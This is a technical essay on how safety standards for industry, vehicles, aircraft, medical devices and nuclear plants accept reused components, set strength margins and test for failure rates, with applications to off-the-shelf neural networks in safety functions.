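The highest SIL at which a device can be accepted depends on how freely the user can program it. An instrument with a few adjustable settings can be accepted up to SIL 3, with a formal assessment and a safety manual. Controllers that users program in a restricted language can be accepted up to SIL 2. Controllers that users program in a general-purpose language must comply with IEC 61508, as must everything at SIL 4. One of the first edition's conditions for accepting a SIL 2 controller on prior use is that the system does not use artificial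 intelligence.

The current edition, IEC (2017), keeps the prior-use route. According to Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*, the owner must now also identify each device accepted this way by revision number and, after any change, justify relying on the old evidence. If a manufacturer replaces a sensor's firmware, the owner may therefore have ten years of records for a product that is no longer on sale.

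### Cars and aircraft

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has separate rules for existing software, existing hardware and service records. A carmaker that reuses a software component has to specify what it must do, test it against that specification in normal and fault conditions, and show that it suits the new use. The effort required for hardware depends on its complexity. A resistor needs little beyond ordinary quality tests, while a simple sensor needs analysis and testing. A microprocessor has too many internal states for anyone to evaluate from outside, so it should preferably be one developed under ISO 26262. If it was not, additional measures against design flaws are needed.

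The standard's proven-in-use clause accepts less statistical confidence than IEC 61508 does. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, an engineering blog from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the levels as 70% for the standard and 95% or 99% for IEC 61508. Under the standard, the carmaker also counts random and systematic failures together, while IEC 61508 applies the same mathematics to systematic failures alone. Analog Devices warns that service records can be unreliable in either case, because units may be in storage as spares, redundancy can hide a failure, and people who restart a device after a glitch often don't report it.

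The carmaker and its suppliers make the case for accepting a part, and independent reviewers examine it at the higher levels. In civil aviation, the regulator decides. Under DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, an applicant can propose *product service history* as another way to meet some of the objectives. The applicant has to show that the earlier environment was relevant, that someone controlled the software's versions throughout, and that users could report problems effectively. The regulator also considers the errors that occurred and the changes made since then. Makers of commercial software rarely keep such records for the regulator, and a long history normally earns credit for only part of the work.

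### Medical devices: assume that the software fails

The medical-software standard IEC 62304 calls such software *software of unknown provenance*, or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for use in a medical device, and older software without adequate development records. A commercial database is SOUP, and so is a company's own code if those records are missing.

Manufacturers don't have to prove how reliable SOUP is. For all but the least critical software, they have to state what they need the SOUP to do and what hardware and software it needs to run. They also record its exact version, and they check the supplier's list of known faults for anything dangerous if a failure could contribute to a hazard. Regulators or their appointed reviewers can challenge the manufacturer's judgements.

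This can work because the standard gives software no credit for being unlikely to fail. The 2006 edition required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of failure wherever a software failure could lead to a hazard. A 2015 amendment replaced that clause, but manufacturers still set the probability of failure to 100% when they decide how critical the software is, and they may count only protection outside the software.

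A manufacturer can assume that software will fail and still calculate a low probability of injury. Suppose a pump's software could run the motor too fast, and the manufacturer assumes that it does. If a separate mechanical limiter fails to stop the motor in 1 case out of 10,000, and 1 in 10 such overdoses injures the patient, the probability of injury is 1 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹, or 10⁻⁵. The manufacturer doesn't need a failure rate for the software, but does need good evidence for the limiter's failure rate.

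### Commercial parts in American reactors and spacecraft

American nuclear plants buy many ordinary industrial parts and accept them for safety use through *commercial-grade dedication*. The federal regulation 10 CFR Part 21 defines this as a process that gives reasonable assurance that the part will perform its safety function. The part then counts as equivalent to one made under a nuclear quality programme. The plant's owner or a specialist supplier can do the work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects it. Whoever dedicates the part also becomes legally responsible for reporting defects in it.

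The method comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body. An engineer lists the part's critical characteristics, which for a relay might include the current its contacts can carry and whether they stay closed in an earthquake. The engineer then checks these characteristics by testing the part, surveying the manufacturer's quality controls, watching production, or reviewing the part's performance record. In 1989 the NRC warned buyers not to rely on the record alone unless the data came from across the industry and an audit had confirmed that the manufacturer controlled changes to the product.

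Software adds characteristics that no bench test can measure, such as how carefully the developers worked. Under EPRI's 1996 guidance, which groups these characteristics under dependability, the buyer examines the development process and the operating history. Since 2022 the NRC has also let buyers use a SIL certificate from an accredited body as evidence of dependability, instead of surveying the supplier themselves.

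Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls a company that argued its software could be used in new American power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without failure. The NRC had Loebl and others study whether there were grounds for accepting the argument.

NASA's older guidance required buyers of commercial electronic parts to put them through extra screening tests. Guidance from its Engineering and Safety Center in 2020 and 2022 gives more weight to the manufacturer's own data, provided the part comes from a leading manufacturer, the production process has been stable for at least a year, and the factory tests every unit electrically. A chip maker that sells millions of identical parts knows far more about their defects than NASA could learn by testing fifty of them. But manufacturers' data include little about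 the effects of radiation in space, so the project's engineers still have to deal with those separately.

### Claim limits and Sizewell B

A *claim limit* is a ceiling on the reliability that anyone may claim for a kind of component, whatever the evidence. IEC 61511 sets one for the control system that runs a process plant from day to day. If that system does not comply with the standard, the owner may claim that it makes an accident at most ten times less likely. According to Derbyshire, the first edition required the factor to be below 10, but engineers commonly used exactly 10, and the second edition changed the limit to allow this.

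In the tank from the previous section, the liquid reaches a dangerous level once every ten years, and the company tolerates one overflow in 1,000 years. Suppose the cause is a delivery driver's mistake, and the ordinary control system can respond by closing a valve. Even if its records show one failure in 500 demands, the company is allowed to claim only one in 10. At that rate, the tank would overflow once in 100 years, so the company still needs a shutdown function with a PFD of 0.1.

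Two independent control systems would give a factor of 10 × 10 = 100, and the tank would meet its target without any safety-rated equipment. Under the second edition, the owner may count at most two such layers against the same accident, and only one if the control system itself started it.

British nuclear regulators ask for two kinds of evidence about computer-based protection. *Production excellence* means that the developers followed good standards throughout, tested thoroughly and made up for any gaps. *Independent confidence-building* means that people with no ties to the supplier examine and test the finished product. An existing product with a weak development record needs extra work to compensate, and good results from the independent tests are not a substitute for that work.

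Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk that started up in 1995, was the first in Britain to use computers for its primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The software had about 100,000 lines of code. Independent analysts examined the source code with mathematical tools and compared it with the compiled program in the machine's memory. Engineers also ran tens of thousands of simulated emergencies.

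Even after all that, the system's claimed PFD was about 10⁻⁴. European nuclear regulators, including Britain's, have since said in a joint position that they treat any lower figure for a single software-based system with extreme caution. If a fault required a shutdown once a year, and the operator could tolerate one failed shutdown in ten million years, a system with a PFD of 10⁻⁴ would fail 1,000 times too often. Sizewell B therefore has a secondary protection system, built from magnetic logic without software, to cover the more frequent faults.

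The limits of 10 and 10⁻⁴ are round numbers based on engineering judgement. They can be too strict for a very good product, but they limit the damage when the evidence turns out to be wrong, as it did for the 787's battery cells.

### What an off-the-shelf trained model could use

Suppose a warehouse wants to stop a robot whenever a person comes near, using a downloaded neural network that finds people in camera images. The network's developers did not follow a safety standard, so the warehouse has to consider the other routes to acceptance.

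A proven-in-use argument fails for a neural network first because two camera pictures are almost never identical. Dividing the pictures into groups helps only if the network treats every picture in a group alike, which nobody can establish by looking at its parameters. The fault records are also likely to be poor because, unlike a program crash, the network's failure to detect a person who is in no danger at the time will probably go unnoticed. Assessing the network after it has been built is difficult because an engineer can read all the code that runs it without learning how it recognises a person, and no one can write a complete specification of what people look like.

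A new version makes acceptance even harder. Say the warehouse has run version 1 on 200 cameras for two years, or 3.5 million camera-hours, and the supplier then releases version 2, retrained on more pictures. With an ordinary program, an engineer could find the lines that changed and argue that the record still holds for the rest. Retraining can change nearly every parameter at once. Version 2 may be better on average and still miss people whom version 1 found, so the old hours are very weak evidence about it. Running the stored pictures through version 2 is a useful test, but it does not restore the service record. The warehouse can also keep version 1 and go without the improvements. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the warehouse may not have that choice, because the supplier can change the model without notice.

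The most promising routes rely on the network for little or none of the risk reduction. The warehouse can assume that the network fails, as a medical manufacturer would, and rely on a light curtain or a limit on the robot's force. A process plant might put a model in its ordinary control system and claim that it reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most. The plant would still need evidence that the model fails less than once in ten demands and that its failures are independent of whatever caused the demand.

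| Route | Main evidence | What it does not allow | Who decides | An off-the-shelf trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, developed to the standard | Certificate and safety manual | A different release or incompatible hardware | Independent assessor | Fails: the developers did not follow the standard |
| IEC 61508, proven in use | Audited hours and faults, identical inputs and hardware | Claims above SIL 2 under the 2016 text | Independent assessor | Fails on inputs, fault records and new versions |
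| IEC 61508, assessed after the fact | Full specification, review of all the code | Software whose code nobody can review | Independent assessor | Fails on the specification and on what a review can reveal |
| IEC 61508, Route 2H | Users' failure data and minimum redundancy | Use as evidence against design flaws | Independent assessor | Could cover only the hardware that runs it |
| IEC 61511, prior use | Owner's records for a stated revision | SIL 4; general-purpose programming | Plant owner | Poor prospects; the 2003 edition bars AI in SIL 2 controllers |
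| IEC 61511, ordinary control system | Independence and basic reliability | A factor above 10 per layer | Plant owner | Possible for a small claim |
| ISO 26262, part 8 | Tests against a specification, or service data | Complex chips on outside tests alone | Carmaker, with independent review | Hard: incomplete specification, and retraining weakens the record |
| DO-178C, service history | Relevant service, version control, problem reports | Credit without the regulator's agreement | Aviation regulator | Unlikely: suitable records rarely exist |
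| IEC 62304, unknown provenance | Stated needs, exact version, known faults | Credit for a low probability of failure | Manufacturer, subject to regulatory review | Possible if protection outside the software is enough |
| US nuclear dedication | Checks of critical characteristics | Reliance on a service record alone, in most cases | Plant owner or supplier, under NRC inspection | Hard to show dependability |
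| UK nuclear practice | Good development and independent checks | Claims much below 10⁻⁴ for one system | Nuclear regulator | Fails on the development record |
| NASA, commercial parts | Manufacturer's data from stable production | Assumptions about radiation | Project engineers | Could cover only the chips that run it |

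## Allowing for uncertain strength by margins, samples and proof tests

Most routes to acceptance depend on how carefully people made a part or how well it has performed. A new bracket or casting may have no service record, and no two pieces of metal have exactly the same strength. Structural engineers therefore make the part stronger than it should need to be. The codes set how much strength they must add, and require more when engineers know less about the part.

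### The basic factor of safety

Aircraft designers multiply the *limit load*, the largest load they expect in service, by a factor of safety to get the *ultimate load*, which the part must withstand without breaking. eCFR's *§ 29.301 Loads*, an American rule for helicopters, defines both terms, and the rules for large aeroplanes use them too. For large aeroplanes, the factor is 1.5 unless another rule sets a different one, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.303 Factor of safety*. A bracket with a limit load of 10 kN must therefore carry 15 kN.

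A safety factor is a single number that has to cover unexpectedly high loads, errors in the stress calculation and small defects in the part. It does not correspond to any particular probability of failure. Suppose two types of bracket both have an average strength of 15 kN and carry a load of 10 kN, which gives each a factor of 1.5 on average strength. If the standard deviation of strength is 5% for the first type and 20% for the second, practically none of the first type will break at that load, but about 1 in 20 of the second will. The designer therefore also needs rules about scatter in strength.

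Even with the factor, the FAA (2014) requires strength tests of the structure unless the applicant has shown that analysis alone is reliable. Another rule requires tests of every "questionable" design detail and part.

### Extra factors for uncertain parts

The current American rules (eCFR) apply a *special factor* on top of the 1.5 to parts whose strength is uncertain, parts likely to deteriorate before their normal replacement, and parts that vary appreciably because of how they are made or inspected. If several special factors apply to a part, the designer uses only the highest.

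Castings show most clearly how evidence can replace strength. A foundry makes a casting by pouring molten metal into a mould, which can leave voids that nobody can see from outside. For a casting whose failure would not endanger the aircraft or seriously injure anyone, the designer can choose among four combinations of strength and evidence:

| Special factor | Inspection of each casting | Further evidence |
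|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Visual | None |
| 1.5 | Visual, plus a penetrating dye that shows surface cracks | None |
| 1.25 | As above, plus X-rays of important internal areas | None |
| 1.0 | As above | Approved specification, sample material tests and load tests of three castings |

If the limit load is 10 kN, a casting that has had only a visual inspection must be designed for 10 × 1.5 × 2.0 = 30 kN. For a casting with all the evidence in the last row, 15 kN is enough. The manufacturer can decide whether the extra metal costs more than the X-rays and tests.

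Every critical casting needs the dye and X-ray inspections, however much extra strength its factor provides. A load test of one casting then allows a factor of 1.5, and tests of three allow 1.25. To use 1.0, the manufacturer must show that the foundry's castings vary no more than similar metal that has been rolled or forged.

The factor for fittings, which join one structural member to another, is at least 1.15. eCFR's *§ 25.625 Fitting factors* waives it if load tests have proved the fitting's strength or if the joint follows an approved practice with comprehensive test data. The largest factor in this group of rules is 6.67, for unusual hinge bearings on control surfaces. It applies "in the absence of a rational investigation", so a designer can avoid it by doing one.

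These numbers come from a list that does not cover every part. For British gliders, the CAA's *CS 22.619 Special factors* requires the designer of an unlisted part to choose a factor that makes failure from inadequate strength improbable. The designer then has to know something about the scatter in the part's strength, which is not necessary when the factor comes from the list.

All these factors are valid only if the part works as its designers intended. Engineers on the Space Shuttle programme claimed a safety margin for rubber seals that hot gas had partly burned through, although the design allowed for no burning (a later section covers this case).

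### Proof tests

Some shapes are too complicated for anyone to calculate their strength reliably. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) pressure vessel code, as reproduced by the Wisconsin State Legislature, covers parts whose strength nobody can compute "with a satisfactory assurance of safety". It provides procedures for establishing the highest pressure at which such a part may work. In Section VIII, the procedure is a proof test under paragraph UG-101.

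In one kind of proof test, the manufacturer raises the pressure in a full-size sample vessel until it bursts, then sets the working pressure at a fraction of the bursting pressure. If the sample bursts at 80 bar and the divisor is 4, the working pressure is 20 bar. The manufacturer doesn't need to know where the stress was highest or why the sample broke there. But the result applies only to vessels of the same design and material, and the divisor has to allow for other vessels being weaker than the sample.

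Manufacturers also do a gentler pressure test on every finished unit. ASME's boiler rules, in another extract from the Wisconsin State Legislature, require a test pressure of at least 1.5 times the working pressure but limit the general stress in the walls to 90% of the level at which the metal starts to deform permanently. This test finds a bad weld in an individual boiler, which a burst test on a different boiler cannot do. Aircraft rules also let a designer assume a higher strength for a material after testing a specimen from each item before use.

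A unit that passes a proof test had no crack large enough to break it on the day of the test, but smaller cracks may remain and grow. NASA relied on proof tests for pressure vessels in the Apollo era. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reusable Shuttle, however, required inspectors to find smaller flaws than a proof test could reveal.

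### Design values from a sample

If engineers can break many specimens of a material, they can choose a strength that nearly all future pieces will exceed. *Statistical Analysis for Static Design Allowable Properties* (Rubadue, 2015) explains the two main definitions of such a strength in the American handbook of aerospace metals. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of the material should be stronger than the *A-basis* value, and at least 90% should be stronger than the *B-basis* value. The A-basis value also may not exceed the minimum in the material's specification.

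The definitions match a requirement in eCFR's *§ 25.613 Material strength properties and material design values*. If a component would lose its integrity when one member fails, the designer must use the 99% value. If there is a second load path, so that other members can safely take over the load, the 90% value is enough.

The number of specimens follows from a short calculation. Suppose engineers break n specimens and use the lowest result as the design value. Let x be the true strength that exactly 99% of the material exceeds. The design value is too high only if every specimen was stronger than x. Each specimen has a 0.99 chance of that, so for n independent specimens the chance is 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05:

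0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The engineers need 299 specimens. For the 90% value, the same calculation gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.90 ≈ 28.4, or 29 specimens.

This calculation does not depend on how the strengths are distributed, so it suits a material that nobody fully understands. Engineers who can show that the results fit a known type of curve can use the whole sample instead of only its weakest member. The handbook then accepts 100 tests for an A-basis value. It also asks for 100 tests for a B-basis value, although the theoretical minimum is 29.

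The calculation assumes that the specimens represent the material the factory will use. Three hundred pieces cut from one plate would mostly show how strong that plate is. The handbook therefore requires the main tensile tests to cover at least ten heats (batches of molten metal) and ten production lots. Rubadue adds that differences between producers are often significant. Boeing's estimate for the 787's battery cells relied on a sample that nobody had shown to be representative.

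### What three tests are worth

A builder who wants to use an unusual beam might afford only three tests. The European structural code covers such cases in Annex D, on design assisted by testing. BSI's *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2002), the British edition, defines a *characteristic strength* that 95% of the product should exceed. The engineer calculates this strength as the sample mean minus k standard deviations, where k depends on the number of tests and on whether the engineer already knows how much the product varies.

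The following example uses a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10:

| Tests | k, variation unknown | Characteristic strength | k, variation known | Characteristic strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.37 | 66 | 1.89 | 81 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 77 | 1.80 | 82 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 81 | 1.72 | 83 |
| 30 | 1.73 | 83 | 1.67 | 83 |
| No limit | 1.64 | 84 | 1.64 | 84 |

With three tests and no earlier knowledge, the builder may claim a strength of 66. Thirty tests with the same mean and scatter would raise this to 83. The beams are equally strong in both cases, so the 17-point difference comes entirely from the 27 extra tests. Only about two of those points come from tests beyond the first ten.

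Knowing the scatter beforehand raises the three-test figure from 66 to 81, almost as much as the extra tests do. BSI recommends using a cautious upper estimate of the scatter, where one is available, instead of treating the scatter as unknown. An engineer with no earlier knowledge is not allowed to assume a standard deviation below 10% of the mean, so three nearly identical results are not enough to claim that the product hardly varies.

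The engineer then divides the characteristic strength by a further safety factor. The annex also gives a direct method, which aims for a strength that only about 1 product in 1,000 falls below. With four tests and unknown variation, its k is 11.40, and the design strength in the example is 100 − 114 = −14. A negative strength is unusable, and in effect it means that four tests alone cannot support so strong a claim. If the engineer already knows the variation, k for four tests is 3.44 and the design strength is 66. Without that knowledge, the engineer needs thirty tests to bring k down to 3.44.

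The European tables correspond to a confidence of about 75%, lower than the 95% in the aircraft rules. Requiring 95% confidence that 99% of the material exceeds the calculated strength would lower it from 83 to 69 for the same thirty results, assuming a normal distribution. Each code adds its own factors for loads and other uncertainties, so the lower confidence doesn't make buildings less safe than aircraft. But using a design strength from one code with the other's factors could give a badly wrong result.

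BSI limits the method to populations that are sufficiently homogeneous, and treats the results as valid only for the specifications and loads tested. Applying them to other conditions requires earlier test results or theory. The replacement code, BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2023), keeps an annex on design assisted by testing. BSI will withdraw the older version in March 2028.

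### Assuming that the part is already cracked

Margins and samples don't protect a part from slow damage in service. For structure whose failure could be catastrophic, the American aircraft rules require *damage tolerance*, which means that a cracked aircraft has to remain safe until somebody finds the crack.

For a structure with a single load path, engineers assume it contains the largest flaw that manufacturing or service damage would probably cause. They calculate how fast a crack would grow from this flaw under the expected loads, and how large it could get before the structure could no longer carry roughly the limit load, without the usual factor of 1.5. They then schedule inspections so that mechanics find the crack before it reaches that size. Where this is impractical, they may instead show that the part will last its whole service life without detectable cracks.

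The rules also let an aircraft enter service before its full-scale fatigue test is complete, provided the FAA has approved a plan for finishing it. Until the test is complete, no aircraft may fly more than half the number of cycles that the test structure has already survived.

Damage tolerance depends on which cracks inspectors can find. Their *probability of detection* is the share of cracks of a given size that they find, and it normally rises with crack size. Engineers need to know the largest crack that inspectors might miss, which is usually far bigger than the smallest they have ever found. The usual measure is the 90/95 crack size, at which inspectors find at least 90% of cracks, with 95% confidence. The Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (MIL-HDBK-1823A, 2009) gives guidance on measuring it.

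In the simplest test, an inspector examines cracks of about the same size, again 29 of them, mixed with uncracked specimens, and has to find every crack. Someone who finds only 90% of such cracks has a 0.9²⁹ chance of passing, or just under 5%. Without the uncracked specimens, an inspector who reported a crack every time would pass.

Instead of testing every inspector this way, NASA publishes standard flaw sizes for common methods that most trained inspectors should be able to find, and designers use these in most of its human spaceflight systems. Parker and colleagues traced some of the sizes to a 1973 study by C. R. Bishop of Rockwell, in which five to seven inspectors tried each method on 420 fatigue cracks in aluminium. Bishop had too few cracks of any one size, so he grouped different sizes together, and one group ranged from 0.017 to 0.178 inches deep. Inspectors found the deep cracks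 easily, which made the shallowest crack in the group look easier to find than it was. Etching had also made many of the cracks visible to the naked eye, and the study included no uncracked specimens.

When Parker and colleagues reanalysed the data with modern methods, they found that most of the published sizes were too optimistic. NASA's *NDE Survey Examines the Origin of Detectable Flaw Sizes* (2022) adds that Bishop had made a key mathematical error and that other sizes came from undocumented judgement. Yet NASA had used the sizes for half a century without failures. Its engineers also assume that the flaw is in the worst place and show that the part would survive several lifetimes. These margins probably made up for the error, so the clean record is weak evidence that the sizes were right.

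### Several chances to find a crack

A single inspection with a 90% detection rate is far from enough. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* points out that it contributes only about a factor of ten towards the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Engineers therefore set the inspection interval so that mechanics have several chances to find the same crack.

Suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from the 90/95 size to the dangerous size. With an inspection every 3,000 flights, mechanics will look at least three times before the crack becomes dangerous, even if it reaches the 90/95 size just after an inspection. If each inspection independently misses one crack in ten, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one crack in 1,000. The real figure could be lower, because the crack is longer and easier to find at each inspection.

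It could also be much worse, because misses are not independent. A crack that one inspector misses may be under a bracket or pressed shut, and it will be just as hard to see next time. The same inspector may also return with the same habits and equipment. Parker and colleagues describe several such influences in Bishop's study: detection varied between inspectors, and cracks made by bending tended to be more open than those made by pulling.

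A small example shows the effect. Nine cracks in ten are open, and inspectors find 95% of them. The remaining tenth are tightly closed, and inspectors find only 45% of those. The average detection rate is still 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. But the share of cracks that three inspections miss is

0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.017

or about one in 60, some 17 times as many as the simple multiplication suggests. Nearly all of them are tightly closed cracks. The Department of Defense handbook lists "Repeated inspections improve POD" as a common misconception about detection statistics. In this example a second look does help, but it helps least with the cracks that most need it. Switching to a method that does not depend on the crack being open would probably do more good than a fourth inspection of the same kind.

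### Which model outputs can take a margin

A margin works when behaviour changes gradually around a known value. A bracket that usually breaks at 15 kN may break at 14 or 16, but repainting it won't make it break at 0.1 kN. Where a sudden change is possible, aircraft rules require more than a margin. An aircraft must be free of flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing apart, up to 15% above its design dive speed. Flight tests must also show no "large and rapid reduction" in damping as the aircraft approaches its maximum test speed. If damping could disappear suddenly, a good result at one speed would be weak evidence of safety at a slightly higher one.

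Some outputs of trained models may vary gradually enough for a margin to work. Suppose the warehouse robot from the previous section uses a network to estimate the distance to the nearest person. Engineers compare its estimates with laser measurements in 299 independent scenes from the operating domain, and the largest overestimate is 0.6 m. By the A-basis calculation, they can be 95% confident that the overestimate is 0.6 m or less in at least 99% of such scenes. They can then have the robot subtract 0.6 m from every estimate, so that it stops earlier, without knowing how the network estimates distance.

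The other 1% of scenes are harder to allow for with a margin. Physics makes it very unlikely that a sound steel bracket has a hundredth of its normal strength, but a network can overlook the nearest person and report the distance to someone 7 m further away. A margin of 0.6 m is far too small to cover that error. To rely on the margin, engineers also need evidence that such large errors are rare enough, or a separate device that catches them.

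A margin also needs a safe direction. A shorter distance estimate is safer. A steering angle is also a number, but adding a few degrees to the left is safer only if the obstacle is on the right.

A class label such as "person" or "no person" has no margin, since nothing lies between a right label and a wrong one. Many networks also produce a score, and engineers can lower the score at which the robot stops. The robot then misses fewer people but has more false alarms. This protects only against errors in which the score would have fallen just below the original threshold. But a network can give a person in an unusual posture a score near zero, and very small changes to a picture can sometimes change the score completely.

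Engineers can sometimes apply the margin to the operating conditions instead. Suppose the runway-sign detector from the first section has to find a sign by the time the aircraft is 40 m away, and tests show that it finds 90% of signs at 60 m. If detection improves steadily as the sign gets closer, the extra 20 m is a margin, and the test closely resembles the one for crack sizes. But the engineers have to check that detection does improve steadily. A low sun behind the sign may make the network miss it at every distance, and then the network will probably be wrong on all 12 successive pictures, just as three inspections can miss the same closed crack.

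Damage tolerance is harder to apply to a model, because it relies on a crack taking thousands of flights to grow from detectable to dangerous. A model's performance may decline slowly as its surroundings change, and regular checks can catch that, but a single wrong label comes without warning, and even the first could cause an accident.

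## Testing enough to support a failure-rate claim

A margin does not help with software that is either right or wrong, or with a model that labels pictures. Engineers who want a failure rate for such a part have to run it and count the failures. They can work out how long to run it with the calculation that gave 299 specimens in the previous section, using hours in place of specimens.

### The 3/T rule

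Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate λ, so that its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Engineers test it for T hours and see no failures. They then ask how high λ could be before such a clean result had less than a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln 0.05 / T ≈ 3/T

If a component runs for T hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is −ln 0.05 / T, or about 3/T. The 99% bound is −ln 0.01 / T, or about 4.6/T. After 1,000 hours without a failure, engineers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below 3 per 1,000 hours. For a function that operates only on demand, the number of demands replaces T.

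*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of this length would finish without failures at most 5% of the time. This is not the probability that this particular controller meets the bound. To calculate that, engineers would also need to know how probable it was before the test.

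A test with one failure can still support a failure-rate claim. Engineers add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none and solve e^(−λT)(1 + λT) = 0.05, which gives λT ≈ 4.74. For two failures, they also add (λT)²/2 inside the brackets.

| Failures seen | 95% bound | 99% bound | Hours to show a rate below 10⁻⁶ at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/T | 4.61/T | 3.0 million |
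| 1 | 4.74/T | 6.64/T | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.30/T | 8.41/T | 6.3 million |

These bounds assume that the engineers chose T beforehand. If they plan a test of 3.0 million hours but allow themselves to extend it to 4.7 million after one failure, a controller with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁶ per hour would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The bounds also assume that nobody repairs the fault. A repair produces a different program, so the engineers have to start counting test hours from zero again unless they can show that the repair changed nothing else.

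A controller that meets the permitted failure rate can still fail the test. One with half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing the 3.0 million hours without a failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. Developers therefore need a controller whose failure rate is several times lower than the rate they want to claim.

### How much testing each level needs

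Ladkin and Littlewood work out the failure-free experience that each band of IEC 61508 would require. The last column converts their 95% figures for continuous use into years:

| Level | PFD below | Clean demands, 95% / 99% | PFH below | Clean hours, 95% / 99% | Years at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 / 46 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ / 4.6 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 / 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ / 4.6 × 10⁶ | 340 |
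| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 / 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ / 4.6 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 / 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ / 4.6 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |

These figures are for the lenient end of each band. The standard's own table, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), uses the strict end, which requires about ten times as much testing. Supporting aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy running continuously, or 340 years for a thousand copies.

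The demand figures are much easier to reach, as the Sizewell B reactor shows. The PFD of 10⁻⁴ mentioned earlier was the original requirement for its primary protection system. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted the reactor on that basis. Engineers later tested the software with demands representative of real use, and the results supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

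Testing faster than real time helps most when demands are rare. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission, and tests that take a tenth of a second each. Testers should expect to wait about 16 days for the first failure if the system receives one input a month in service, but 1.14 million years if it receives ten inputs a second, as a flight control computer does. Even the 16-day estimate is optimistic, because slow systems usually need more than a tenth of a second to process each input and someone has to check every answer.

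### When the arithmetic is valid

The formula gives a result for any log of operating hours, even when that result is meaningless. Ladkin and Littlewood require evidence that testers detected every failure, that trials were independent, that the probability of failure stayed constant, and that future inputs will have exactly the same distribution as past ones.

Testing must also detect failures that another fault hides. If a log records only one failure in five, finding no failures in it supports an upper bound of 15/T on the failure rate, instead of 3/T. If nobody knows what share of failures the log records, it supports no bound.

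Trials are independent only if each one starts from a known state. Many reactor protection systems meet this condition because they reset completely after each demand. The Linux operating system does not, because it leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers. Software that stores recent inputs, such as a function that reacts when a temperature rises too fast, can still meet the condition if engineers count the whole sequence of readings as one input.

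A long run of tests without failures may mean that the software is reliable, or that the tests are not independent and keep repeating one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor who starts with weak evidence and cannot rule out such dependence should, to be conservative, become less confident in the software's reliability as failure-free tests accumulate.

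The maintenance-mode and GPS examples violate the condition on future inputs in different ways. If the combination that switches on maintenance mode occurs once in 10,000 hours in the new application, the failure rate is at least 10⁻⁴ per hour, even if the old log contains 100 million failure-free hours. Somebody could have looked for that combination, but in the GPS case the developer did not know that the satellite signal was an input, so a log of the known inputs would have looked complete.

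### Why testing cannot reach 10⁻⁹

Developers usually find and repair faults during testing, and discarding all the test hours before the last repair seems wasteful. *Reliability growth models* use the data from those hours by fitting a curve to the failure rate as it falls from one repair to the next and extending the curve to the current version.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission equals 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted curve predicts that the developers would reach this after removing 23 faults, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The prediction assumes that the curve keeps its shape over eleven further orders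 of magnitude, which nobody could check.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), published the same year, explains why further testing brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining faults are harder to find and improve reliability less when removed. In a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total test time rose nearly 12-fold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a new fault, and ruling that out by observation takes another long run without failures.

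They also give a rule of thumb for someone who starts with no opinion about a program. After t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is one half, so a thousand hours of successful testing give even odds for the next thousand. An observer who wants even odds for a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must already have nearly that much confidence in the program before the test starts.

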